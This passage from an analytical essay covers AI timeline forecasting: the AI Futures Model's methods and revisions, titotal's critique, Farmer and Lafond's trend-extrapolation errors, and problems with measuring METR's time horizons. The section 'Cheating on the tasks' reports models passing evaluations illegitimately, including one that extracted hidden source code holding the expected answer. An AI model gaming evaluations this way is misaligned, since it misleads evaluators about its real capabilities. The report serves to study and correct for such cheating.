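where u is the present speed-up, U is the speed-up at which AC arrives, and d is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's median estimates are u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5. The excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) = 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, AC arrives in May 2028.

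The evidence for the current speed-up is poor. A METR study found a speed-up of between 1.04x and 1.2x, but METR believes this is too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees estimated it at 4x on average. Lifland and colleagues say Kokotajlo's 2x estimate is a judgement that considers both results and other evidence.

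Anthropic's surveys also suggest a doubling time. The reported speed-up rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the excess over 1x doubled about every two months, from 0.25 to 3. Part of that rise came from Mythos Preview, a model ahead of Anthropic's long-run trend, and correcting for it gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo uses 5 months because Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, believe growth is slower. If employees always exaggerate the excess by the same proportion, the doubling time will still be correct, but the estimate of the present speed-up will be too high.

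This example uses invented probabilities to show how uncertainty about these inputs becomes a distribution of dates. The table gives the number of months from August 2026 until AC for three values of each input, with the required speed-up fixed at 20x.

| Present speed-up | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 23 | 33 | 53 |
| 2x | 15 | 21 | 34 |
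| 4x | 9 | 13 | 21 |

Suppose the middle value of each input has a 50% chance, the values on either side have 25% each, and the two inputs are independent. The central cell then has a 25% chance, the four corners have 6.25% each and the other four cells have 12.5% each. Sorting the cells by date gives a p10 of 13 months (September 2027), a median of 21 months (May 2028) and a p90 of 34 months (June 2029). The p90 is further from the median than the p10 is, even though growth doesn't slow in any of these runs. A full simulation does the same with thousands of draws from continuous ranges.

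The result also depends on how the inputs vary together. If a low present speed-up always came with slow doubling and a high one with fast doubling, there would be a 25% chance of 9 months, a 50% chance of 21 and a 25% chance of 53. The median would not change, but the distance from p10 to p90 would grow from 21 months to 43. A forecaster who specifies each input carefully but draws them independently can therefore produce a distribution that is far too narrow.

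The required speed-up matters less. Raising it from 10x to 40x adds 2.1 doublings, or about 11 months at Kokotajlo's rate, while raising the required time horizon from one month to 100 years adds 10.2 doublings. This is the main reason Lifland and colleagues now prefer coding speed-up to the time horizon for dating AC, although METR can measure the time horizon more directly.

### From three methods to one model

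The full model starts from the same estimates of the present speed-up and its growth rate, but it calculates the speed-up needed for AC instead of fixing it in advance. It assumes that coding tasks vary in difficulty and that AI automates more of them as its capability rises. The present speed-up and its doubling time determine how the difficulties are spread, and the model uses that spread to calculate the capability at which AI could do all the coding. In the median case, this corresponds to a speed-up of 32x. Kokotajlo uses 20x in the simple version because the full model doesn't account for the possibility that AI completes coding tasks less efficiently than people do.

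In the full model, the share of tasks that AI has automated follows a logistic curve. The AI Futures Project explains that the curve's ceiling is above 100% because a ceiling of exactly 100% would mean that humans always remained better at some important coding tasks. This choice excludes one reason why AC might never arrive. It also makes the speed-up grow almost exponentially when AC is far off and faster than exponentially as AC gets closer.

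A separate method uses revenue to estimate how capable AI must be to reach AC. The leading AI company's annual revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the forecaster guesses a company's annual revenue when it reaches AC and converts that into a score on the index. Revenue also depends on prices, profit margins and how much computing power the company reserves for customers. Lifland and colleagues allow for this by assuming that revenue now grows fivefold to sevenfold a year, although Anthropic's had grown tenfold a year for several years.

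Each forecaster gives weights to the speed-up, revenue and time-horizon methods, and the model mixes the results. For example, if the weights were 50%, 25% and 25%, half of the runs in the final distribution would come from the speed-up method and a quarter from each of the others. A mixture preserves the disagreement between methods. If one method gave 2028 and another 2040, the mixture would contain runs near both dates, whereas averaging them would give 2034, which neither method supports.

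In August the three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo treated as a reason for more confidence. It is a fairly weak reason, because the methods use the same projections of computing power and the same people chose the inputs. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views, and Lifland saw the simple model's results before he set his speed-up inputs. If investment in AI collapsed, all three methods would probably be wrong in the same direction.

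### The August 2026 forecasts and their late tails

The published forecasts start from the model's output, which each forecaster then adjusts for what the model leaves out. Lifland and colleagues gave these percentiles for AC:

| Forecaster | p10 | p50 | p90 | Distance from p10 to p90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | 3 years |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 23 years |
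| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 43 years |

The three p10s are within five months of each other and the medians are about two years apart, but the p90s are forty years apart. All three forecasts therefore give a government much the same answer about how soon it might need an emergency plan. Part of this agreement about early dates is unavoidable, since nobody forecasting in August 2026 could put AC before that month. For an investor concerned that AC might still be absent in 2045, Kokotajlo's forecast puts the chance below 10%, while the other two put it above 10%.

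The simple calculation can't produce a p90 of 2050 or 2070 from the inputs in the earlier table, because even their slowest combination reaches AC around the start of 2031. Later dates require slower growth or a higher requirement for AC. In the full model, growth in the supply of chips, energy, investment and researchers can slow. With the time-horizon method, a forecaster can also assume that each doubling is harder than the last, or that AC needs a horizon of many human lifetimes. If growth is slow and the requirement is high, reaching AC can take decades.

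The forecasters' adjustments can make the late tail even longer. Halstead's runs gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%, which moved his p90 from soon after January 2035 to January 2050. He worried about unknown errors in the model, and that problems with alignment and with AI's judgement about what is true might eventually limit its usefulness for coding. Lifland's late tail had more support from his model, which already had a p90 of 2062 in December 2025. In August, Kokotajlo instead narrowed the model's distribution slightly and moved it a month earlier.

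To carry his adjustment over to the later milestones, Halstead gave the runs different weights. Suppose 90% of runs reach AC by 2035 and the forecaster believes the right figure is 80%. Each of those runs gets a weight of 80/90, or 0.89, and each of the other runs gets a weight of 20/10, or 2. The forecaster calculates the percentiles for TED-AI from the weighted runs. Lifland and colleagues report that Halstead also capped the time from AC to TED-AI in many runs, because the model omits faster hardware production, and set a minimum of six months in a quarter of them to allow for bottlenecks the model might have missed.

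The far end of the tail is the least reliable part of the simulation. The group's rule of thumb is that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has lasted so far. METR's time-horizon series begins in 2019, so the rule would support extrapolating until about 2033. Some runs continue into the 2050s and beyond, but the group says it would never confidently extrapolate the trend for thirty years. A p90 of 2070 is better understood as Lifland's judgement that AC has a 10% chance of taking more than four decades than as a calculation of when AC would arrive in those cases.

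All of these dates are conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. Lifland and colleagues adopted this condition explicitly in August, after finding that some of them were assuming no non-technical slowdowns even though they had described their forecasts as allowing for them. A reader who gives a 30% chance to a slowdown that would delay AC beyond April 2030 would have to lower Kokotajlo's 90% chance of AC by that date to 63%, so April 2030 would no longer be the p90.

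### The AI 2027 model and titotal's critique

The AI Futures Model replaced an earlier simulation that accompanied *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario published in April 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) used that earlier simulation to estimate when an AI company would have a superhuman coder, a somewhat harder milestone than AC. To reach it, the company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

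Their simpler method extended METR's time horizon from 15 minutes in March 2025. Lifland's median requirement was a horizon of 10 years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years, and his median doubling time was 4.5 months. He gave a 45% chance to exponential growth, in which the doubling time stays constant. He gave another 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 10% to subexponential growth, in which each takes 10% more. The table shows how long the horizon takes to reach two requirements under each assumption, counting a year as 2,000 working hours and ignoring any speedup of research by AI.

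| Growth of the time horizon | Months to a 10-year horizon | Months to a 1,200-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Superexponential | 37 | 41 |
| Exponential | 73 | 104 |
| Subexponential | 168 | 366 |

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. The modeled time horizon therefore becomes infinite before the end of 2028, so it meets any requirement by then. The subexponential runs take 14 years to reach the lower requirement and 30 years to reach the higher one, so they can make up much of the late tail even with a 10% weight.

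The second method began with RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when AI would match the best humans on it, then added the time needed to overcome seven remaining obstacles, such as large codebases, vague instructions and high costs. Lifland's medians for the seven add up to about 42 months at the 2024 rate of progress, but the median total is longer because each range is skewed towards long delays. His 80% interval for the time-horizon obstacle, for example, ran from 2 to 144 months.

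In 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a detailed critique of the model and its code. The most serious objection concerned superexponential growth, which covers any of the infinitely many curves that grow faster than an exponential. In titotal's example, two such curves, each with three adjustable parameters, fitted METR's data closely, but by 2030 one reached an infinite horizon and the other only a few months. Historical data could not be used to choose between them, so the forecast depended on the modellers' reasons for preferring one curve.

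A less damaging complaint was that every run started from a horizon of exactly 15 minutes, even though METR's measurements had wide error bars. A factor-of-two error in the starting horizon adds or removes only one doubling, which takes 4.5 months at the median. More importantly, titotal found two problems that simulating more runs would not fix. The model had been tested little against data, and its published description did not match the code in places.

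Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before titotal published it. He accepted some of its points and disagreed with others on methodology. He had already begun to revise the model in response to feedback. His median from the time-horizon method moved from 2027 to 2029, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2052. His median from the RE-Bench method moved from 2028 to 2030, with an interval from 2026 to 2095. These changes addressed some of titotal's objections, but titotal thought that most still applied.

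In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic also disclosed an error in how the code handled AI's effect on research before the superhuman coder arrived. If AI sped up progress by 1.1x at the start and 8.5x at the end, the speed-up halfway should have been 1.87x, but the code produced 3.06x. Correcting the error moved the median by about nine months. They added a warning that the forecast relied heavily on intuitive judgement.

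The replacement model put the median arrival of the superhuman coder up to five years later than the time-horizon method had. About two of the five years came from assuming that AI would have less influence on research before it could do all the coding, partly because the old model had ignored the growing difficulty of finding new improvements. Revised estimates of the inputs, slower growth in computing power and staff, and the need for computing power to run experiments each added about a year. The AI Futures Project says improvements to the model changed its views more than new evidence about AI did. This supports titotal's general complaint, since errors in the model's structure had mattered more than most of the uncertainty the simulation was meant to represent.

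Forecasters still disagreed about superexponential growth after the new model came out. When Kokotajlo made the time horizon grow exponentially and left his other inputs alone, AC arrived five years later, in 2034. With a recent doubling time of about four months, it arrived in 2030. A reader who tried exponential growth on the model's website got 2042. At the time, titotal thought METR's plain exponential had held up better than the superexponential growth in the AI 2027 model, and asked for the new model to be tested against data. Switching to coding speed-up makes the shape of the curve less important, but it replaces a measured quantity with one that depends heavily on surveys.

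### Revisions after new evidence

Lifland's own median for the automation of coding was 2030 in April 2025, mid-2032 in December 2025, mid-2030 in April 2026 and January 2030 in August 2026. The first and last of these medians both fall in 2030, but the first was for a harder milestone. Kokotajlo's median for AC moved from 2030 to mid-2028 and then to November 2027.

The forecasts changed in April 2026 because the AI Futures Project added new models to its data and adopted METR's new task suite, and because both forecasters shortened their estimates of the doubling time. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he required for AC from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a constant four-month doubling time, that change alone would bring AC forward by about six months.

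A larger revision followed in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range from 1.3x to 3x, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was speeding up overall progress by 1.7x. Less than three months earlier, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the simulation had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

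The group then kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate. Fewer than 400 of the 10,000 runs with Kokotajlo's inputs would have a speed-up of at least 1.7x in November. Among the matching runs, the median date for SAR was February 2027. Also requiring the runs to match an estimated 1.2x speed-up in May gave later dates, because it excluded many runs in which acceleration was growing faster. Simple extrapolations that left out further automation gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The forecasters predict SAR in 2027 and give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

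Zvi accepts the direction of the revision but puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the normal expectation. He points out that when progress is accelerating, a small change in the rate of acceleration can move the date dramatically, and that past observations are noisy. This problem especially affects the filtered runs, because they depend on METR's rough estimate and on the small part of the original distribution that happened to match it.

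Filtering also assumes that the model is right and that the world has turned out to be one of its rarer runs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster assigns 80% probability to a model under which the observed speed-up had a 4% chance, and 20% to an alternative under which it had a 50% chance. After the observation, the alternative has a probability of 0.10/(0.10 + 0.032), or 76%. Lifland and colleagues looked for mistakes in the model that could explain the surprise but reached no strong conclusion. Until they do, the forecaster in this example should give most weight to an alternative model that nobody has specified.

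## How far ahead can a trend be projected when its rate changes?

A forecaster who doesn't know which growth model is right can still check how far simple extrapolations have missed for other technologies. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) does this for 53 technologies with falling costs, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing, polystyrene and milk. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 and dropped 13, such as crude oil and nuclear electricity, that showed no statistically significant improvement. They chose which to drop using the whole record, which a forecaster at the time could not have seen, so their results probably make extrapolation look a little safer than it was.

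### A random walk with drift

Let y be the natural logarithm of a technology's cost. Farmer and Lafond's basic model is

y_t = y_{t−1} + μ + n_t

where μ is the drift, or average change per year, and n_t is a random shock with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of K, the volatility. If μ is −0.10, the cost falls by about 10% in a typical year. An older method draws a straight line through the logarithms and treats each departure from it as temporary. In a random walk, shocks are permanent. If a shortage makes solar panels 20% dearer this year, the forecast for every later year starts from the higher price.

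To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster averages the last m yearly changes and projects that average, μ̂, from today's cost. The forecast error is then

error = τ(μ − μ̂) + the sum of the next τ shocks

The sum of τ independent shocks has a variance of τK². The estimated drift has a variance of K²/m, and projecting it τ years ahead multiplies that by τ². In units of K², the average squared error is therefore

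τ + τ²/m

The τ term comes from chance variation, and the τ²/m term comes from uncertainty in the estimated growth rate. The two are equal when the forecast horizon τ equals the record length m. Beyond that horizon, uncertainty in the growth rate contributes more to forecast error than future shocks do.

With m = 7 and τ = 20, the squared error is 20 + 400/7 ≈ 77.1, so the error is √77.1 ≈ 8.8 times the one-year volatility. A forecaster who knew the true drift would have an error of √20 ≈ 4.5 times the volatility. The table gives the same calculation for other distances, as multiples of K.

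| Years ahead | Forecaster knows the drift | Drift estimated from 30 yearly changes | Drift estimated from 7 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 5.8 | 8.8 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 11.5 | 20.2 |

In practice the forecaster must also estimate K, which multiplies the squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3) and raises 8.8 to 10.8.

### Testing the formula on past forecasts

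Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, which means making a forecast using only the data available at a past date and comparing it with what happened. They made 6,391 forecasts, each based on five yearly changes and looking up to 20 years ahead. They divided each error by the technology's estimated volatility so that they could pool errors from technologies as different as milk and transistors.

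The errors grew with distance much as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Shocks in consecutive years tended to go in the same direction, so they cancelled less than independent shocks would. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by adding a share θ of the previous year's shock to each new one. For m = 7 and τ = 20, setting θ = 0.63 raises the error from 8.8 to 11.7 times the volatility, even if the forecaster knows K. They chose that value because it matched the observed errors, but averaging direct estimates across technologies gave only 0.25. The hindcasts are therefore better evidence for how errors grow with distance than for their exact size.

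Forecasts more than 11 years ahead also showed some sign of a bias towards overestimating progress, but few technologies had records long enough to test this properly.

### Why the expected cost diverges

If the logarithm of cost follows a normal distribution, the median cost depends only on the average logarithm, but the mean cost also depends on the variance:

mean cost = median cost × e^(variance/2)

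The median forecast cost falls by a constant percentage a year, but the variance contains a τ²/m term that eventually grows fast enough to outweigh that fall. Farmer and Lafond point out that parameter uncertainty therefore makes the expected cost diverge at long horizons, which is one reason they forecast the median.

Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15 for solar panel costs. If a forecaster had obtained the same estimates from only five yearly changes, with independent shocks, the expected cost would fall for 20 years, return to today's level after 39 and then rise without limit. The median cost in year 39 would be 2% of today's. With the 33 yearly changes they actually had, the expected cost would take 260 years to return to today's level.

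The expected cost rises because there is a small chance that the true drift is upward, and over a long enough period the costs in those cases grow large enough to dominate the average. When the forecaster also has to estimate volatility, the errors follow a Student t distribution, whose tails are so heavy that the expected cost is infinite at every horizon, even one year.

Expected shortfall (ES) is also an average, so it has the same problem. If losses from AI grew in proportion to some exponentially growing capability, the ES of those losses could be infinite even though every percentile was finite. An analyst can cap the loss at, say, the value of the whole economy, but the ES would then depend heavily on the cap.

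### Three growth rates for the time horizon

The same arithmetic applies to the logarithm of METR's time horizon, which grows instead of falling. METR estimated in January 2026 that the 50% horizon had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, every 130.8 days since 2023 and every 88.6 days since 2024. The table shows how long the horizon would take at each rate to grow from 16 hours, METR's lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview, to three longer horizons. A month is 167 working hours and a year is 2,000.

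| Horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every 196.5 days | Doubling every 130.8 days | Doubling every 88.6 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 3.4 | 1.8 years | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |
| One year | 7.0 | 3.75 years | 2.5 years | 1.7 years |
| 100 years | 13.6 | 7.3 years | 4.9 years | 3.3 years |

METR gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023. At those rates, reaching a one-year horizon would take 2.0 to 3.1 years. The three windows give a wider range, from 1.7 to 3.75 years, so a forecaster who publishes the interval for only one window leaves out much of the uncertainty about the rate.

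Farmer and Lafond's results also allow a rough estimate of the chance variation. They found that faster-improving technologies are more volatile, with volatility (K) equal to about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement in logarithms. The time horizon's long-run growth is 1.29 a year on that scale, which gives a volatility of about 1.0. This estimate extends their relationship well beyond their evidence, because the fastest technology in their data, DNA sequencing, improved at 0.84 a year. With seven yearly changes and independent shocks, the horizon then has a 10% chance of exceeding 2,000 hours after 2.1 years, 50% after 3.75 years and 90% after 7.8 years.

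This forecast is usable for the next few years. After 20 years, the typical error in the same illustration is a factor of about 6,500 in either direction, which makes the forecast of very little use for predicting what AI will be able to do. The two parts of the squared error become equal after seven years, around 2033, which is also when the extrapolation would end under the AI Futures Project's rule of thumb.

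These figures assume a constant drift. Farmer and Lafond note that squared forecast errors can grow faster than τ² under plausible processes with a changing drift.

### Choosing a window and looking for breaks

The simplest response to a changing rate is to discard older data, but this makes the estimate noisier. Suppose a forecaster has seven yearly changes and suspects that the rate rose by an amount δ two years ago. If so, averaging all seven tends to underestimate the current rate, because five come from the slower period. If the yearly shocks are independent with standard deviation K, averaging only the last two changes removes this bias but raises the variance of the estimated rate from K²/7 to K²/2. The shorter window then gives a smaller average squared error only if δ is larger than about 0.84K. The forecaster doesn't know δ and can't estimate it reliably from only two yearly changes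 at the new rate.

Farmer and Lafond found that forecast errors fell as they lengthened the window from 4 yearly changes to 16, roughly as expected if the drift were constant. This supports using the longest window for an ordinary technology. It is weaker evidence for doing so with AI, where the rates since 2019 and since 2024 differ by more than a factor of two.

A forecaster can also compromise between the long-run trend and a faster one. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls that the trend since 2019 implied a time horizon of a little under 20 hours at the end of 2026. In January she raised her median to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. By early March she thought this forecast was much too conservative, since METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released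 two and a half months after the previous leader. But the 95% interval for METR's estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wider than the range between her 20th and 80th percentiles for December.

Some forecasters look for a structural break, a lasting change in the rate at a particular date. They search for a date where one trend before it and another after it fit the data much better than a single trend, and then project the later trend. If they test enough dates, random fluctuations will often look like a break.

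Even when a trend's rate really changes, the new rate may not last. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes METR's early explanation that growth accelerated in 2024 because companies had begun training models to carry out long sequences of actions. METR thought this training might continue to speed up growth, or might be a one-time gain that companies would soon exhaust. At the time, the long-run trend implied a one-month horizon in 2030, and the recent trend implied one in 2027.

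The same problem affects METR's estimate that Anthropic's rate of progress roughly doubled after October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier rate on Anthropic's own benchmark index. METR also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the apparent acceleration would be a return to the normal rate.

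### Rates that switch or wander

In a regime-switching model, growth alternates between two or more rates, with some chance of a switch each year. Suppose the time horizon doubles every 88.6 days in fast periods and every 196.5 days in slow ones, the chance of a switch is 20% a year, and both starting states are equally likely. The standard deviation of total growth after 20 years is then about 10 doublings. If one of the rates is permanent but the forecaster doesn't know which, it is about 23 doublings. Switching narrows the forecast because fast and slow periods partly offset each other.

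That makes regime switching an attractive but risky assumption for a long-range forecast. A forecaster needs a record of several switches to estimate the chance of one, and METR's series contains at most one. The 20% in this example is invented, and anyone forecasting AI progress would have to invent a number too.

Economists who forecast GDP over several decades face a similar problem, and one of their methods is to let the growth rate wander slowly. If the drift changes each year by a random amount with a standard deviation of sK, the squared error, in units of K², grows by a further

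s² × τ(τ + 1)(2τ + 1)/6

For long forecasts, the error variance added by a changing rate grows roughly with the cube of the forecast distance. With s = 0.2 and τ = 20, it adds 115 to the earlier variance of 77, which raises the error from 8.8 to 13.9 times the volatility. These figures leave out the extra difficulty of estimating a drift that changes.

The forecaster must also estimate s, and a short series contains very little information about slow changes. Growth economists can reduce this problem by combining the histories of many countries, much as Farmer and Lafond used one value of θ for all their technologies. AI forecasters have far fewer comparable histories.

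### Curves that bend

Many technologies follow an S-curve, in which growth starts out exponential and slows as it approaches a ceiling. In a logistic S-curve, the growth rate of a horizon h is r(1 − h/C), where r is the initial rate and C is the ceiling. If the ceiling is 200 hours and the present horizon is 16 hours, growth is only 8% slower than it would be without a ceiling, so a doubling time of 131 days becomes 142 days. This is well within METR's interval of 107 to 161 days, so a forecaster could fail to notice a ceiling that would prevent AI from ever reaching a one-year horizon.

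Overall progress can continue even when particular methods reach their limits. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes Ray Kurzweil's argument that each technology levels off but a successor then begins a steeper S-curve, so that progress across the whole sequence remains exponential. A forecaster who uses this idea has to estimate when the next method will arrive. If it arrives ten years later than estimated, everything that depends on it will also be ten years late.

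Growth could also be faster than exponential. The AI Futures Project argues that people manage long projects by using general skills such as planning, organisation and memory to divide the work into smaller goals. Once AI has those skills, extending its time horizon from one year to 100,000 years might require fewer new abilities than extending it from one second to one day. This is a reasonable argument for some acceleration, but it doesn't establish how much less time each doubling should take or when the acceleration should start.

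The choice of curve matters more for distant targets, as the AI 2027 model showed. If the time horizon starts at 16 hours and first doubles in 131 days, a one-year horizon arrives in 1.9 years under that model's superexponential assumption, 2.5 under its exponential one and 3.4 under its subexponential one. A 100-year horizon arrives in 2.7, 4.9 and 9.5 years, respectively.

### Averaging over models

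A forecaster who cannot choose between these models can mix them, as the AI Futures Project does with its three methods. The variance of the mixture is

average variance within the models + variance between their means

Over ten years, METR's three doubling times give 18.6, 27.9 and 41.2 doublings. Weighting them equally and treating each as exact gives a standard deviation of 9.3 doublings, or a factor of about 600 in each direction. Adding chance variation or a possible ceiling would make the forecast wider still.

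The weak point of averaging models is the choice of weights, which past data often can't settle, as titotal's two curves showed. The forecaster's judgement therefore determines most of the result. Averaging also can't account for a model that nobody included.

The mean horizon is a poor summary of such a mixture because a single curve that reaches an infinite horizon by a given year makes the mean for that year infinite, even if the forecaster gives that curve only a 1% weight. The percentiles of the arrival date don't have this problem.

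### Errors in the measured horizon

Measurement errors also affect a projection. If every measured horizon is off by the same proportion, the projected dates move only a little, as they do when the AI 2027 model's starting horizon is wrong. An error that affects recent models more than old ones is worse, because it changes the estimated growth rate.

METR's estimated trend became steeper when it changed its task suite in January. The new suite lowered the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which moves the projected date of a one-year horizon almost five months earlier. METR thinks the new suite is better, but that the added tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend. It also tested fewer models on the new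 suite.

METR corrected a separate mistake in March. Its formula for fitting the success curve had included a penalty on steep curves, which made every curve too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% (METR, 2026). According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.0, but the measured trend since 2023 barely changed, with a doubling time of 129 days in METR's later fit.

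The shortage of long tasks is harder to correct. The suite that METR used until autumn 2026 had no tasks longer than 30 hours. Of the 31 tasks that would take a person at least eight hours, METR had measured human times for only five and estimated the rest. When METR compared such estimates with measured times on other tasks, 80% were within a factor of four of the true length. Because the estimates are noisy, the longest ones are likely to be too high. METR thinks that correcting for this could reduce the strongest models' 50% horizons by about 30%, although it couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere between zero and 60%.

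A few results can also change a model's horizon substantially:

- METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered performance was better. Without failures on easy tasks, the formula fitted a steeper curve, which predicted less success on long ones.
- When METR removed the tasks it had published, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The difference came almost entirely from a handful of AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

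At a doubling time of 131 days, a 40% reduction delays a projected date by only about three months. If the reduction applied only to the latest model and METR had fitted the rate over two years, the doubling time would rise from 89 days to about 97. These errors matter a lot when comparing two models released a few months apart, but much less when choosing between 1.7 and 3.75 years.

### Cheating on the tasks

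More capable models have also found ways to pass without doing the task. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR concluded that its time horizon estimate depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating.

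An evaluator can count a cheating attempt as a success, discard it or count it as a failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent passes half of its 100 attempts at 16-hour tasks, and 20 of the passes involve cheating. Its success rate is 50% if the evaluator counts those 20 as successes, 37.5% if the evaluator discards them and 30% if they count as failures. With a success curve of slope β = 1, the 50% horizon is 16, 9.6 or 6.9 hours, respectively.

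Counting illegitimate successes would affect every model's horizon similarly if the rate of cheating stayed constant. But the rate may be rising, which would make growth in horizons look faster than it is. Metavert cites a finding that at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate.

### What an hour of task length means

METR's standard straight line assumes that each tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this using results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They fitted a single flexible curve for all the systems, relating human time to difficulty. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to METR's line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than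 going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the extra flexibility was justified by dividing the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicting each group's results from the other four. Their two models had better average scores than a version of METR's method on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the methods nearly agreed for the strongest systems.

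They don't dispute the exponential trend. When they estimated each system's ability without converting it into human time, the estimates were almost linear in the logarithm of METR's horizon (R² = 0.996). METR's trend therefore seems to track a real improvement in performance on these tasks.

The conversion into hours is less certain, especially beyond the longest task in the suite. Going from 30 hours to 2,000 takes another six doublings, and difficulty may not rise steadily over that range. A modest improvement could take AI across most of that distance if the difficulty curve has another flat stretch, but if the curve becomes steep, the horizon could almost stop growing while AI keeps improving at the same rate.

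### Ordinary research and tasks that require judgement

The growth rate may also differ outside METR's task suite. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate on real research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for those taking two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those taking four to eight hours. Even in October, the agents failed more than half the time on tasks far shorter than METR's 16-hour lower bound.

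A rough calculation from these four percentages helps to explain why observers disagree about the trend. If the tasks in the two groups are assumed to take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the type of curve METR uses gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, not much slower than METR's trend since 2023. But the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, because the success curve becomes less steep. Naam relies on the 80% level when he criticises METR's chart. The 80% figures in this calculation are much less reliable than the 50% figures, because they depend on extending the curve to tasks much shorter than those in either group.

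METR has since tried to address the shortage of long tasks and the lack of messy ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents its latest evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added tasks it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, and that some capabilities continue to improve exponentially.

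The evaluations also included work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train AI more easily on coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers, than on choosing a research direction, where success may take months to recognise. A milestone that depends on such choices could arrive much later than the trend in coding tasks implies.

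## What happens to the forecast if AI speeds up AI research?

Past trends come from a period when people did most AI research. If AI takes over that work, each improvement also speeds up the next one, so the growth rate depends on how capable AI already is. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that this loop could compress years of progress into months or less. Only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research, and copies of a good enough AI could add the equivalent of millions more. The AI Futures Model simulates this kind of loop with many inputs, but a single equation can show what the forecast depends on.

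### The feedback equation

Economists often model the pace of discovery as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is the rate at which it improves, and E is the effective amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the labour doubles the rate of improvement. The exponent β, which is unrelated to the β in METR's success curve, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

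Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computing power. Software that is twice as efficient can then run twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to A. Substituting this gives the feedback equation:

dA/dt = cA^(1+ε), where ε = λ − β

The constant c sets the initial speed. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of cA^ε. As software improves, this rate rises if ε is positive, stays constant if ε is zero, and falls if ε is negative.

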